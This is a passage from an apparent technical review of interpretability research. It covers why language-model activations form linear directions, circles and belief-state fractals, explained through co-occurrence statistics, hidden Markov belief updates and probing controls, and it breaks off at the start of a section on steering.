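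In simulations with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them, the differences for each concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2, the difference between French and Spanish passages aligned better with the French–Spanish word direction than with unrelated ones, though much less closely than in the simulations. The proof about gradient descent covers only a small part of the training problem. The theory also covers only concepts with two values, so it doesn't explain why months would form a circle.

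### How parallel the directions become

Real concept directions are rarely perfectly parallel. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solve the whole course of training exactly for a simpler network, with two linear layers and a squared-error loss. Its inputs have a shape and a colour. The average hidden vector for shape s and colour c, each +1 or −1, is

μ(s, c) = m + s·u + c·v + s·c·n

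where n is the interaction, the part specific to particular combinations of shape and colour. Changing the shape moves the vector by 2(u + n) for red objects and by 2(u − n) for blue ones. If u and n are perpendicular, the cosine between these two shape directions is

α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν = ‖n‖²/‖u‖²

If ν_x and ν_y are the same ratio for the network's inputs and its training targets, the cosine at the end of training is

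α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y))/(1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

The directions become exactly parallel if either the inputs or the targets have no interaction. With ν_x = 1 and ν_y = 0.25, the final cosine is only 1/3.

If ν_x ν_y is below 1 and the starting weights are very small, α rises almost to 1, stays there for a long time, then falls to its final value. Two networks trained on the same data could therefore differ in how linear they look because one started with smaller weights or stopped training earlier. Adding layers brings the final α closer to that of the targets.

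To get exact solutions, Yang and colleagues assume that the output layer is always at its optimum and that the data are symmetric between the two values of each concept. They also extend the theory to very wide two-layer networks with a non-linear function and prove that two common types of such function never increase a positive α and generally reduce it. To test this in Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, they removed the non-linear function from the feed-forward block just before the activations they measured. Word pairs became more parallel for all 18 bilingual concepts, such as English–Spanish, but the accuracy of linear probes on new words rose by only about one percentage point.

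### What a linear readout requires

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the architecture makes linear structure necessary. Attention heads and the output layer read the residual stream by multiplying it by matrices. If such a matrix reads a feature from the activation h as the number w·h, then two activations that give the same number differ only in directions perpendicular to w. This readout can therefore detect the feature only along w, whatever the context.

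The proof is valid, but its conclusion adds little to its premise, because Saurez and colleagues' definition of a feature requires that a linear function can recover it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a model must store sarcasm, for example, in a linearly readable way. Feed-forward layers are non-linear, so they can also use information that no single linear readout recovers. And w, like any probe vector, may not point in the feature's direction.

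Their experiment is more informative than the theorem. They trained small transformers on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. In earlier studies of modular arithmetic, transformers arranged the numbers in circles. Saurez and colleagues replaced the usual output matrix with a small non-linear network. One resulting model reached about 95% accuracy without a circle, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In other runs, a circle appeared and the probe succeeded.

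This suggests that a linear output layer encourages linear structure. But it isn't evidence that the architecture explains that structure better than the objective does, because Jiang and colleagues' proofs also assume a linear output layer.

### From word counts to coordinates

The data account begins with word-embedding models such as word2vec, which are much simpler than transformers. They learn one vector per word, using only how often pairs of words occur near each other. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the shapes these vectors form.

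Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the probability of finding words i and j within a few words of each other. The normalised co-occurrence is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)]

M_ij is 0 if words i and j appear together as often as chance would predict, positive if they appear together more often, and −2 if they never do. Karkada and other colleagues found earlier that word2vec approximately fits vectors whose dot products match this table, so that w_i·w_j ≈ M_ij.

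When there are fewer dimensions than words, the best approximation uses the leading eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that M multiplies by a single factor, called its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector gives every word one coordinate, which is the word's entry in the eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue.

Suppose that how often two months co-occur depends only on the time between them, so that January and February co-occur as often as June and July. Each row of M is then the previous row shifted by one month, and the eigenvectors of any such matrix are sines and cosines.

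We can show this with four seasons, where each season has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighbour and 0.2 with the opposite season.

| Pattern | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Sine | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2 |

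Multiplying the cosine pattern by M gives 1 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.8 for winter and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 for spring. The result is 0.8 times the original pattern, so the pattern's eigenvalue is 0.8. The sine pattern must have the same eigenvalue, because shifting the seasons forward by one turns the cosine pattern into the sine pattern and leaves M unchanged.

Subtracting the average vector (centring) removes the constant pattern. The other eigenvalues add up to 1.8, and the equal pair accounts for 1.6 of that, or 89% of the variance. After scaling each pattern to length 1, the coordinates are:

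| Season | Cosine | Sine | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Spring | 0 | 0.63 | −0.22 |
| Summer | −0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Autumn | 0 | −0.63 | −0.22 |

The first two coordinates put the seasons on a circle. The third puts winter and summer above the circle's plane and spring and autumn below it. Without the third coordinate, the four points would form a square, and the step from winter to spring would be parallel to the step from autumn to summer. The third coordinate reduces the cosine between those steps from 1 to (0.8 − 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6, the same value that Yang and colleagues' formula gives for ν = 0.2/0.8.

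Other sets of similarities give other shapes. For example, the words "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree" might have a similarity of 0.5 within animals and within plants, and 0.2 between the two groups. After centring, the leading pattern separates animals from plants, with an eigenvalue of 1.1. Two weaker patterns, with eigenvalues of 0.5, separate bird from fish and flower from tree. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* extends this calculation to larger family trees. Karkada and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Korchinski and colleagues that uses the same matrix to derive the parallelograms behind "king" minus "man" plus "woman" for yes-or-no attributes such as gender.

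### Months, years and states

Twelve months allow more waves than four seasons, including one that completes two cycles a year and one that completes three. In Wikipedia, co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially as the time between two months grows. For a concept with many evenly spaced values, Karkada and colleagues calculate that the variance of the wave with n cycles is then proportional to

1/(1 + (πσn)²)

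where σ measures how slowly the co-occurrence falls. Slow waves have the most variance, so a two-dimensional plot shows a circle, and the ripples appear only in further dimensions. Years don't wrap around, so their waves form an open curve instead.

Karkada and colleagues estimated σ from the counts in 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, not from the vectors they wanted to predict. The predicted curves for months and years closely resembled the curves in word vectors trained on the same text and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B. For American states, the main patterns varied slowly across the map, as the theory predicts when co-occurrence depends on geographical distance.

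The results also depart from the theory in informative ways. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss the wars that those years don't behave like others. The word vector for "May" is out of place among the other months because "May" is also a verb. The theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their overall scale, partly because it ignores the real matrix's many negative eigenvalues. For Gemma, the comparison is mostly visual, and some of the geometry comes from spelling. The model processes years one digit at a time, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations.

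The theory also explains why linear probes can read a year from a curve. The probe approximates a straight line with a weighted sum of waves. For evenly spaced points on a loop, the slowest wave explains 61% of the variance in position and the first ten together explain 94%. The remaining error falls in proportion to 1/r, where r is the number of principal components available to the probe. Karkada and colleagues found this rate in the training error of probes on word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020. For places, which have two coordinates, the theory predicts a slower rate of 1/√r. Because a linear probe can read the year from a curve, its success is poor evidence that the model stores years along a straight line.

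### Deleting the links between months

The months can form a circle even without data on how often they appear near each other. Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry in the matrix to 0, the value for months that co-occur only as often as chance predicts. (They describe this as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but that would have made the entries for different months −2.) With 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors were close to the original entries.

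The circle survived because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears near "December" more than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. If N words vary with the season, the leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to N, but the edit changes only 12 × 12 = 144 entries, so the leading eigenvectors barely change when N is large. A vector with limited dimensions is built from those eigenvectors, so it fills in the missing entries.

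Karkada and colleagues checked this explanation by building vectors from the edited entries for the 12 months plus a few other words. Adding ten highly seasonal words restored the order of the months, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not. The circle therefore reflects the seasonal vocabulary as a whole. This makes the data account more plausible for large models, whose training text is full of indirect clues, but also harder to test by deleting text. The deletion test covered only word vectors.

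### Chords and stars

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory from shifts, such as moving the calendar forward by a month, to other symmetries. Their result covers any group of transformations that leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged and can turn any word in the set into any other. They prove that the coordinates are then built from the group's irreducible representations, the smallest sets of functions that the transformations mix only with each other. For shifts around a circle, each set is a sine and a cosine. For rotations of a sphere, the functions are the spherical harmonics, which come in sets of three, five, seven and so on.

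They compared the predicted and actual positions of three families of words. The last column gives the average cosine after shuffling the labels, where they reported it.

| Words and source | Cosine with prediction | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Months, word vectors from Wikipedia | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Chords, vectors from 371 Bach chorales | 0.98 | – |
| Chords, activations of the small transformer ChordBERT | 0.91 | – |
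| Stars and constellations, vectors from four observing guides | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Stars and constellations, activations of Mistral Large 2 | 0.92 | 0.12 |

The symmetries of the 24 major and minor chords are transposition (moving every note by the same interval) and inversion (which turns major chords into minor ones and vice versa). Storan and colleagues found that a table with these symmetries explained 82% of the variance in Bach's chord co-occurrences with 19 free numbers instead of 300. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much. The symmetry allows several pairs of interleaved circles, one for major and one for minor chords, and the co-occurrence counts determine which pair dominates. In Bach, the dominant pair follows the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement in music theory.

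For ChordBERT, however, Storan and colleagues computed the prediction from the model's own activations. The high cosine shows that those activations have the symmetry, but not that the symmetry came from the counts.

A new prediction about how large language models represent the stars is that the sphere Berdnikov and Liokumovich found in activations should be only the first set of harmonics, followed by a second set of five coordinates. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the published activations and found the sets in the predicted order in five of the seven models. In Mistral Large 2, the second set had a cosine of 0.73 with the prediction, compared with 0.17 for shuffled labels.

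The evidence that this structure comes from text is weaker. Storan and colleagues started with 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which co-occurrence was significantly correlated with closeness in the sky. In a sample of Wikipedia 130 times as long as those four books, the correlation was only 0.01. Their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text like the four books would produce a sphere as clear as Mistral's. A large model's training data could well include that much, but it will also include plenty of text in which names like "Gemini" and "Mercury" have nothing to do with the sky.

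A fixed table of word pairs also can't explain why the sphere nearly vanished from the leading components on prompts about temperature. Explaining this requires an account of how the model uses its context.

### Distances along a curve

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) shows when distance along a curve matches distance in the concept itself, such as the number of days between two dates. The result rests on two assumptions. The first is that each value of the concept has its own point on the curve, and the points vary continuously with the value. The second is that, for values a small distance d apart, the cosine between their vectors is g(d²), where g is a smooth function that decreases from 1.

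The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine, so for nearby values

(distance between vectors)² ≈ −2g′(0)·d²

Each small step along the concept corresponds to a step along the curve that is √(−2g′(0)) times as long. This factor is the same everywhere, so when the steps are added up, distance along the curve is proportional to distance along the concept, however much the curve bends.

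Modell and colleagues tested this on dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, where distance along the curve correlated at 0.97 with the time between dates. The match for colours was weaker. For the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 Small, the order along the curve was almost perfect, but recent years were further apart than early ones. When they replaced each year with log(2019 − year), counting back from GPT-2's release, the correlation rose to 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose the scale after seeing the uniform one fail, so it needs testing on a model with a different release date.

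The logarithmic scale is hard to reconcile with the data account, because Karkada and colleagues assume that how often two years appear together depends only on the number of years between them. The two findings are compatible if GPT-2's training text, which came from web pages rather than Wikipedia, discusses recent years in finer detail. Counting mentions of each year in a reconstruction of that text would show whether it does.

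The theories also differ for very small steps. If similarity falls exponentially with d, the squared distance between vectors is proportional to d rather than d², so g isn't smooth at zero and a continuous curve would be infinitely long. Keeping only the slower waves removes this problem. The problem can't be detected from evenly spaced years, because every step from one year to the next has the same length.

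### Why some facts are linear and others are not

Whether a relation is linear also depends on how often its terms appear together. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations such as a country's capital. They used eight examples of a relation to estimate a linear map that approximates the model's computation from the activation for "France" in a middle layer to the final activation that produces "Paris". They then used the map to edit the activation for one subject, such as a country, and measured how often the model gave another subject's answer, which they call the causality score.

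They counted how often each subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence of OLMo, a family of models with public training data. Average co-occurrence correlated with causality at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency alone and 0.59 for object frequency alone. Relations typically had causality scores above 0.9 once their subjects and objects had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, the threshold held at every stage of training they checked, so the number of exposures seems to matter more than the total amount of training.

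This partly answers Lee and colleagues' question of why some features are linear and others are not. It also allows predictions in the other direction, from linearity to training frequency. A regression fitted to OLMo estimated how often objects appeared in GPT-J's training data, and 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten, compared with 31% for always guessing the average frequency and 42% for estimates based on GPT-J's answer probabilities and accuracy.

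However, a model can know a fact without representing it linearly. When asked which constellation a star belongs to, OLMo-7B was right 84% of the time after a few examples, but the causality score was 44%. These stars and constellations had co-occurred about 21 times on average in the training data. The study is also correlational, so common relations may be linear for another reason, such as being simpler. Training two models on the same facts at different frequencies would test the effect of frequency directly.

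### Beyond pairs of words

A word vector is the same in every sentence, but an activation depends on its context. For example, when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the activations for the months in Gemma 2 2B form a more circular arrangement from layer to layer. Pair counts don't explain how the model does this.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured how much averages can explain about the middle layers. For each attention head, they calculated the average attention from each token in the vocabulary to each other token across a corpus. They then applied these averages and the model's own feed-forward layers to the input vectors, layer by layer. The result tracked each token's average activation through models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B, with no fitted parameters.

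Replacing the attention averages with co-occurrence statistics made the predictions worse, so even the average geometry of the middle layers depends on something the model has learned beyond co-occurrence. But the attention averages correlate strongly with co-occurrence, and Adler and colleagues think this helps explain why co-occurrence seems to matter so much in real models.

Pair statistics may matter most early in training. Adler and colleagues replaced every attention head with its average in three sizes of the Pythia model, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Early in training, this did not change the loss on real text. It began to raise the loss at around the time the models learned induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the prompt, and the increase then grew. This is consistent with the idea that the data provide a rough initial geometry and later training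 adds computations that adapt it to each prompt.

Some shapes can't come from word counts in the training data. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiment, for example, the activations for unrelated words formed a grid when a random walk set the order of the words in the prompt. Neighbouring words co-occur within that prompt, so a similar eigenvector calculation might still describe the grid. But Karkada and colleagues' proof is about how training adjusts weights, and it doesn't explain how a model with fixed weights could do the equivalent while reading. The curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters in a line poses a different problem, because the count isn't a word and has no row in the co-occurrence table. Belief-state geometry, which starts from the whole preceding text instead of pairs of words, could in principle cover both cases.

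### Results that would count against the data account

The data account is compatible with some versions of the other two. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes concepts as principal components of the training-data statistics, which a model learns through next-token prediction. On this view, the objective and the architecture make the model encode the main patterns in the text, and the text determines their shape. The data account conflicts mainly with the idea that models form circles because their calculations require them.

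GPT-2 is evidence against the rival theory that circles form because the model computes with them. It has circles for weekdays and months but does no better than guessing at calendar arithmetic. Modular arithmetic supports the theory, because transformers can learn a circle there even when pair counts contain none. In a complete table of divisions modulo 97, leaving out zero, every pair of numbers occurs equally often, and the structure is in the triples of two inputs and an answer. Circles therefore don't require pair statistics, although pair statistics may produce most circles in models of ordinary text.

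One could separate the two explanations by training language models on edited text. Shuffling the names of the months independently in each document would remove both the direct and the seasonal clues to their order. The text would also include calendar problems that keep the usual names and use every interval equally often, so that the problems wouldn't favor any pair of months. If the months still formed a circle in calendar order, pair statistics couldn't be the cause. If the circle disappeared even though the model solved the problems, the need to calculate would be the weaker explanation. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) examines the related question of when semantic geometry emerges in next-token prediction without help from co-occurrence.

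An easier test would use models whose training data are public, such as OLMo. Researchers could count how often star names occur together in that data and use the counts to predict the sphere and its higher harmonics before looking at the activations. If the activations contained a clear sphere but the counts had no matching pattern, even through indirect links through other words, that would be strong evidence against the data account.

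## Do activations encode beliefs about hidden states?

Belief-state geometry starts from what a model can work out while it reads, rather than from counts over the whole training text. An ideal predictor of a source with hidden states can't see which state the source is in, so it keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities after every token. Researchers call this list of probabilities a belief state, or a belief. The idea comes from computational mechanics, a theory about the limits of prediction. If transformers do something similar, their activations should contain these probabilities, in an arrangement that one can calculate before training any network.

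### One update, worked through

A hidden Markov model is a source that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. The standard example here, Mess3, has three states (A, B and C) and three tokens (a, b and c). At each step, the source stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter of its current state with probability 0.85, or each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

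Let η be the current belief, and let T^(x) be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i moves to state j and emits x. After token x, the new belief is

η′ = ηT^(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT^(x))

Before any text, states A, B and C each have probability 1/3. If the first token is a, their probabilities become 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If the next token is b, the source may have changed state before emitting it. Before accounting for b, A therefore has probability 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.7725, and B and C have 0.11375 each. Multiplying these by each state's probability of emitting b gives 0.0579, 0.0967 and 0.0085. Dividing by their sum gives the second-to-last belief in this table.

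| Text so far | A | B | C | Place in the triangle of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | Centre |
| a | 85% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 78% of the way from the centre to corner A |
| ab | 35.5% | 59.3% | 5.2% | Near the side from A to B, closer to B |
| ba | 59.3% | 35.5% | 5.2% | Near the same side, closer to A |

Each corner of the triangle stands for certainty about one state. A new token maps the triangle into a smaller one closer to that token's corner, and the next token does the same to the result. The points for the 59,049 possible texts of ten tokens therefore form a fractal pattern of copies within copies.

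### The fractal in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer transformer with 64-dimensional activations on text from Mess3. For every possible input of up to ten tokens, they calculated the ideal belief and recorded the last layer's activation. They fitted a linear map from activations to beliefs, and its output reproduced the predicted fractal.

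A regression with 64 input variables might force activations into a chosen shape, so the paper included several controls. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. A map fitted to beliefs shuffled among the inputs sent every activation to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training.

However, a network could pass the Mess3 test by representing only its next-token probabilities. These are a linear function of the belief and form the same fractal at 66% of the size. The linear fit isn't automatic, because the output equation requires the logarithms of those probabilities rather than the probabilities themselves, but it is much less surprising than it looks.

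### Same next token, different future

Other processes separate the two explanations. Shai and colleagues describe one that repeats a simple pattern: a 0, a 1, then a random bit. A predictor that doesn't know where in the pattern the text started has these beliefs:

| Text so far | Belief about what comes next | Next token is 0 | Token after that is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The 0, the 1 or the random bit, equally likely | 50% | 50% |
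| 10 | The 0 or the 1, equally likely | 50% | 25% |
| 01 | Certainly the random bit | 50% | 100% |

All three beliefs give the same next-token probabilities but different probabilities for later tokens. The pullback Fisher metric measures only the effect on the next token, so moving an activation from one of these beliefs to another would have zero length in that metric.

Shai and colleagues also ran the test on a more complicated process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which share a next-token prediction. Distances between the beliefs recovered from the transformer matched distances between the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. This is the most important result in the paper, because a theory based on the output layer alone doesn't predict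 it. However, it was checked less rigorously than the result for Mess3. No single layer contained the geometry, so they combined the activations of all the layers, which gave the regression several times as many coordinates to fit with, and the held-out test covered only Mess3.

A next-token predictor may keep such distinctions because information that is useless for the next token can matter for the one after. A recurrent network has access to the past only through its current state, so it has to carry that information forward. A transformer can recompute it from earlier tokens, so the theory offers less of a guarantee that a transformer will keep the distinctions. The theory also doesn't guarantee that beliefs are represented linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the same process perfectly without a linear representation of the beliefs.

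### What attention can compute

Bayesian updating works through the tokens in order, and each step multiplies and rescales the last result. An attention head instead adds up one contribution from each earlier position. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what the best sum of this kind would look like. It starts from the belief before any text and adds, for each token, the correction that this token would justify on its own:

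r = P(state) + Σ_s [P(state | token at position s) − P(state)]

In Mess3, each step back multiplies the correction by 1 − 3x, where x is the probability of moving to a particular other state. In the example above, x is 0.05, so the factor is 0.85. For the text "ab", the sum is (0.51, 0.63, −0.14), while the true belief is (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Because the sum has a negative entry, it lies outside the triangle and isn't a probability distribution. Over all texts, these points form their own fractal.

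Piotrowski and colleagues found this second fractal in one-layer transformers, between the attention and feed-forward layers. The vectors that the attention head moved between positions pointed towards the corners of a triangle, and its attention weights decayed with distance at about the predicted rate. The feed-forward layer then transformed the result into the true belief geometry.

Their sharpest prediction concerns sources that change state often. If x is above 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so the corrections must alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head shouldn't be enough. One-head transformers failed to form the right geometry, while two-head transformers succeeded by using opposite vectors in the two heads. Few results about activations follow so directly from a property of the data and a property of the architecture. But the match is only partial,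 and is best when a state emits its own letter 20% to 60% of the time. The predicted token embeddings have the wrong sign at the first two positions, and the feed-forward part has no comparable derivation.

### What an untrained network already contains

A simple sum over recent tokens can sometimes approximate a belief well, which makes probe scores hard to interpret. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) trained two-layer transformers on sources with four hidden states and six tokens, at three levels of ambiguity. Linear probes recovered the ideal beliefs with R² values of 0.925, 0.849 and 0.777. But probes on an untrained transformer did about as well, and probes given only the last four tokens matched or beat both.

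| How clearly tokens reveal the state | Probe error, trained | Probe error, untrained | Probe error, last four tokens | Effect of swapping in another state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 | 0.227 |
| Moderately | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 | 0.072 |
| Barely | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 | 0.002 |

The errors are KL divergences from the ideal belief. For the last column, Abdullah X grouped the activations into four clusters, replaced one activation with another from the same cluster or a different one, and measured how much more the output changed when the replacement came from a different cluster. The trained models' outputs clearly depended on the cluster when tokens were informative, which the probe scores alone couldn't establish.

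These results mean that a high R² for beliefs is weak evidence unless it is compared with results from an untrained network and a probe on recent tokens. They don't overturn the Mess3 findings, because the error there fell during training. Also, a linear probe on a list of recent tokens can only add up separate contributions from each token, so it can produce a fractal like the one after attention but not the final one.

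### Several hidden processes at once

A realistic source has many hidden variables, and the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Five variables with three states each have 243 combinations, so a joint belief about them varies in 242 dimensions. If the variables are independent given the text, five separate two-dimensional beliefs contain the same information. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five independent three-state processes, merging their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. About 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance in the activations, compared with a prediction of 10 for separate beliefs and 135 for a joint one. The five beliefs occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces.

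The softmax equation explains the low dimension more simply. When the processes are independent, the probability of a merged token is a product of five probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. A final vector λ with 12 dimensions can produce every such sum, whether or not the network tracks hidden states. Shai and colleagues note that in their processes each belief corresponds to exactly one distribution over that process's part of the next token, so the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

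A second experiment is harder to explain that way. It replaced a share of the tokens with random ones, which makes beliefs about the five processes depend on each other. Keeping a separate belief about each process then loses information, yet the networks still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions early in training. The activations expanded into more dimensions later, and expanded further when there was more noise. The networks seem to learn the approximation with separate beliefs first.

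### A language model that infers a mean and a spread

All of these networks were small and trained on artificial sources. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) instead prompted an ordinary language model, Llama-3.2-1B, with whole numbers between 0 and 999, separated by commas and drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution.

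The activations for different means, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, formed a smooth curve. The activations for different standard deviations, with the mean fixed at 500, formed a second curve roughly perpendicular to the first. A set of linear probes picked the right mean out of nine with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last. A single probe worked only near the means it was trained to separate. For example, one trained to separate 300 from 350 became less accurate for pairs of means further along the curve.

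Sarfati and colleagues then changed the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. An ideal observer who assumed a single fixed distribution would average all the numbers, and so would expect a mean of 336 after 100 more. Llama doesn't behave like that observer. The mean of its predicted distribution moved to 700 much faster, while the standard deviation jumped and took about 300 tokens to settle. Llama might behave like an observer who expects occasional changes, and it did adapt faster after several switches. But which behaviour is ideal depends on what the observer assumes about the source, and almost any behaviour is ideal under some assumption.

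They also steered last-layer activations from a mean of 300 towards 700. Halfway along a straight line, the output had a mean of 500 but far too large a standard deviation. Steering along a curve fitted through the average activations kept the standard deviation close to 100. As with the weekday curves, the fitted curve passes through the average activation for 500, so steering along it was nearly certain to succeed at that point. Steering with interpolated probe vectors also preserved the standard deviation, but only between means of about 300 and 500.

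Sarfati and colleagues attribute the widening to the curvature of the set of activations. That can't be the whole explanation, because for exact normal distributions the relevant set is flat. The logit of the number n would be

(μ/σ²)·n − n²/(2σ²) + constant

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. With σ fixed, this is linear in μ, so averaging the λ vectors for 300 and 700 would give exactly the distribution with mean 500 and the same σ. Something else must bend the set. The final rescaling step is one candidate, since the steering happened before it. Small departures from normality are another. Suppose each output put 1% of its probability evenly on all 1,000 numbers. The standard deviation at either end would be only about 106, but averaging the logits would raise it to about 190 in the middle, because the averaging greatly amplifies the tails.

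They also found that adding the curve for the mean to the curve for the standard deviation doesn't give the right activations when both change. The formula's first term divides μ by σ², so the effect of the mean depends on the standard deviation even in a perfect model.

### When nobody knows the true process

No one can calculate the ideal belief for ordinary text, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a hidden variable to otherwise ordinary text. Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated SAE directions at a time. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Because Jerpelea knew this rule and Gemma's probabilities, he or she could compute the ideal belief at every token.

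A 110-million-parameter transformer trained on these documents encoded the belief with an R² of 0.49. A probe picked the right direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. A control model, trained on text where the direction jumped to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the current direction from the words, and only the 0.08 difference comes from having learned the ring. Consistent with this, the difference vanished on text before the first change, where the ring doesn't help.

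Jerpelea also tested whether the eight directions lay on a ring. Belief-state geometry places beliefs held with certainty at the corners of a simplex, but a linear map doesn't fix the distances between those corners. The theory doesn't predict that neighbouring directions should be closer together, or that Monday should be closer to Tuesday than to Thursday. The average activations for the eight directions formed a ring in the first analysis, but each average included tokens written just after a change, when traces of a neighbouring direction remained. When Jerpelea used only text from before the first change, the ring no longer appeared in the first two principal components. A ring in the right order still explained 38% of the variance between the averages, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The average over all orders is necessarily 2/7, or 29%, so the effect is real but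 modest. Jerpelea ran no interventions, so it is unknown whether the model uses the ring.

Searching a large model for belief geometry is harder when none has been planted. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) grouped SAE directions from Gemma-2-9B and looked for groups whose activity filled a triangle or tetrahedron. In 5 of 13 candidate groups, position in the shape predicted next-token probabilities better than the best single SAE feature did, for at least some inputs. None of three random groups passed this test, but that would happen 29% of the time even if candidates were no more likely to pass than random groups. Beating a single feature is also weak evidence, because a position in a triangle consists of two numbers rather than one. Steering scores for the random groups overlapped with those for the candidates, and only one group, apparently about grammatical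 person, did well on both prediction and steering. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

Other work uses "belief" more loosely. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B after each sentence of a story how happy, sad or frightening the story was so far. Linear probes on activations from the story alone predicted these ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger, and such side effects tended to be larger between emotions that lay closer together (a correlation of 0.65). There is no correct probability of sadness to compare the ratings with, so these results can't show that the model updates as an ideal predictor would.

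Shai and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same text, so even a perfect description of the text wouldn't determine which hidden states to look for. It would determine only the probabilities of all possible futures, and the most compact description of those needn't be a list of state probabilities. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) extends the linear-map test to such cases, including one whose state is a point on a sphere.

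The other obstacle is that the simplex for a board game or a natural language would have far more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model has to compress it. A model could do this by keeping a separate belief for each variable, which is consistent with OthelloGPT's square-by-square representation of the board. But separate beliefs don't explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts. A simplex over the 150 possible values would need 149 dimensions, and the model's curve takes up about six. The theory identifies which distinctions a perfect predictor must keep, but not which ones a limited model will drop or blur.

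One prediction still applies when the source of the data is unknown. When two prompts have nearly the same next-token probabilities but different likely continuations, the activations at their last positions should differ in a way that affects the later text. Researchers could find such pairs by sampling continuations, then swap the activations and check whether the continuations swap too.

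## Can a theory predict how strongly and how reliably steering works?

A good theory of steering would predict the model's response at each steering strength, as a dose–response curve does for a drug. It would also predict which prompts steering works on. Researchers have derived two such response curves, but most of what they know about reliability comes from correlations.

### Adding to the log-odds

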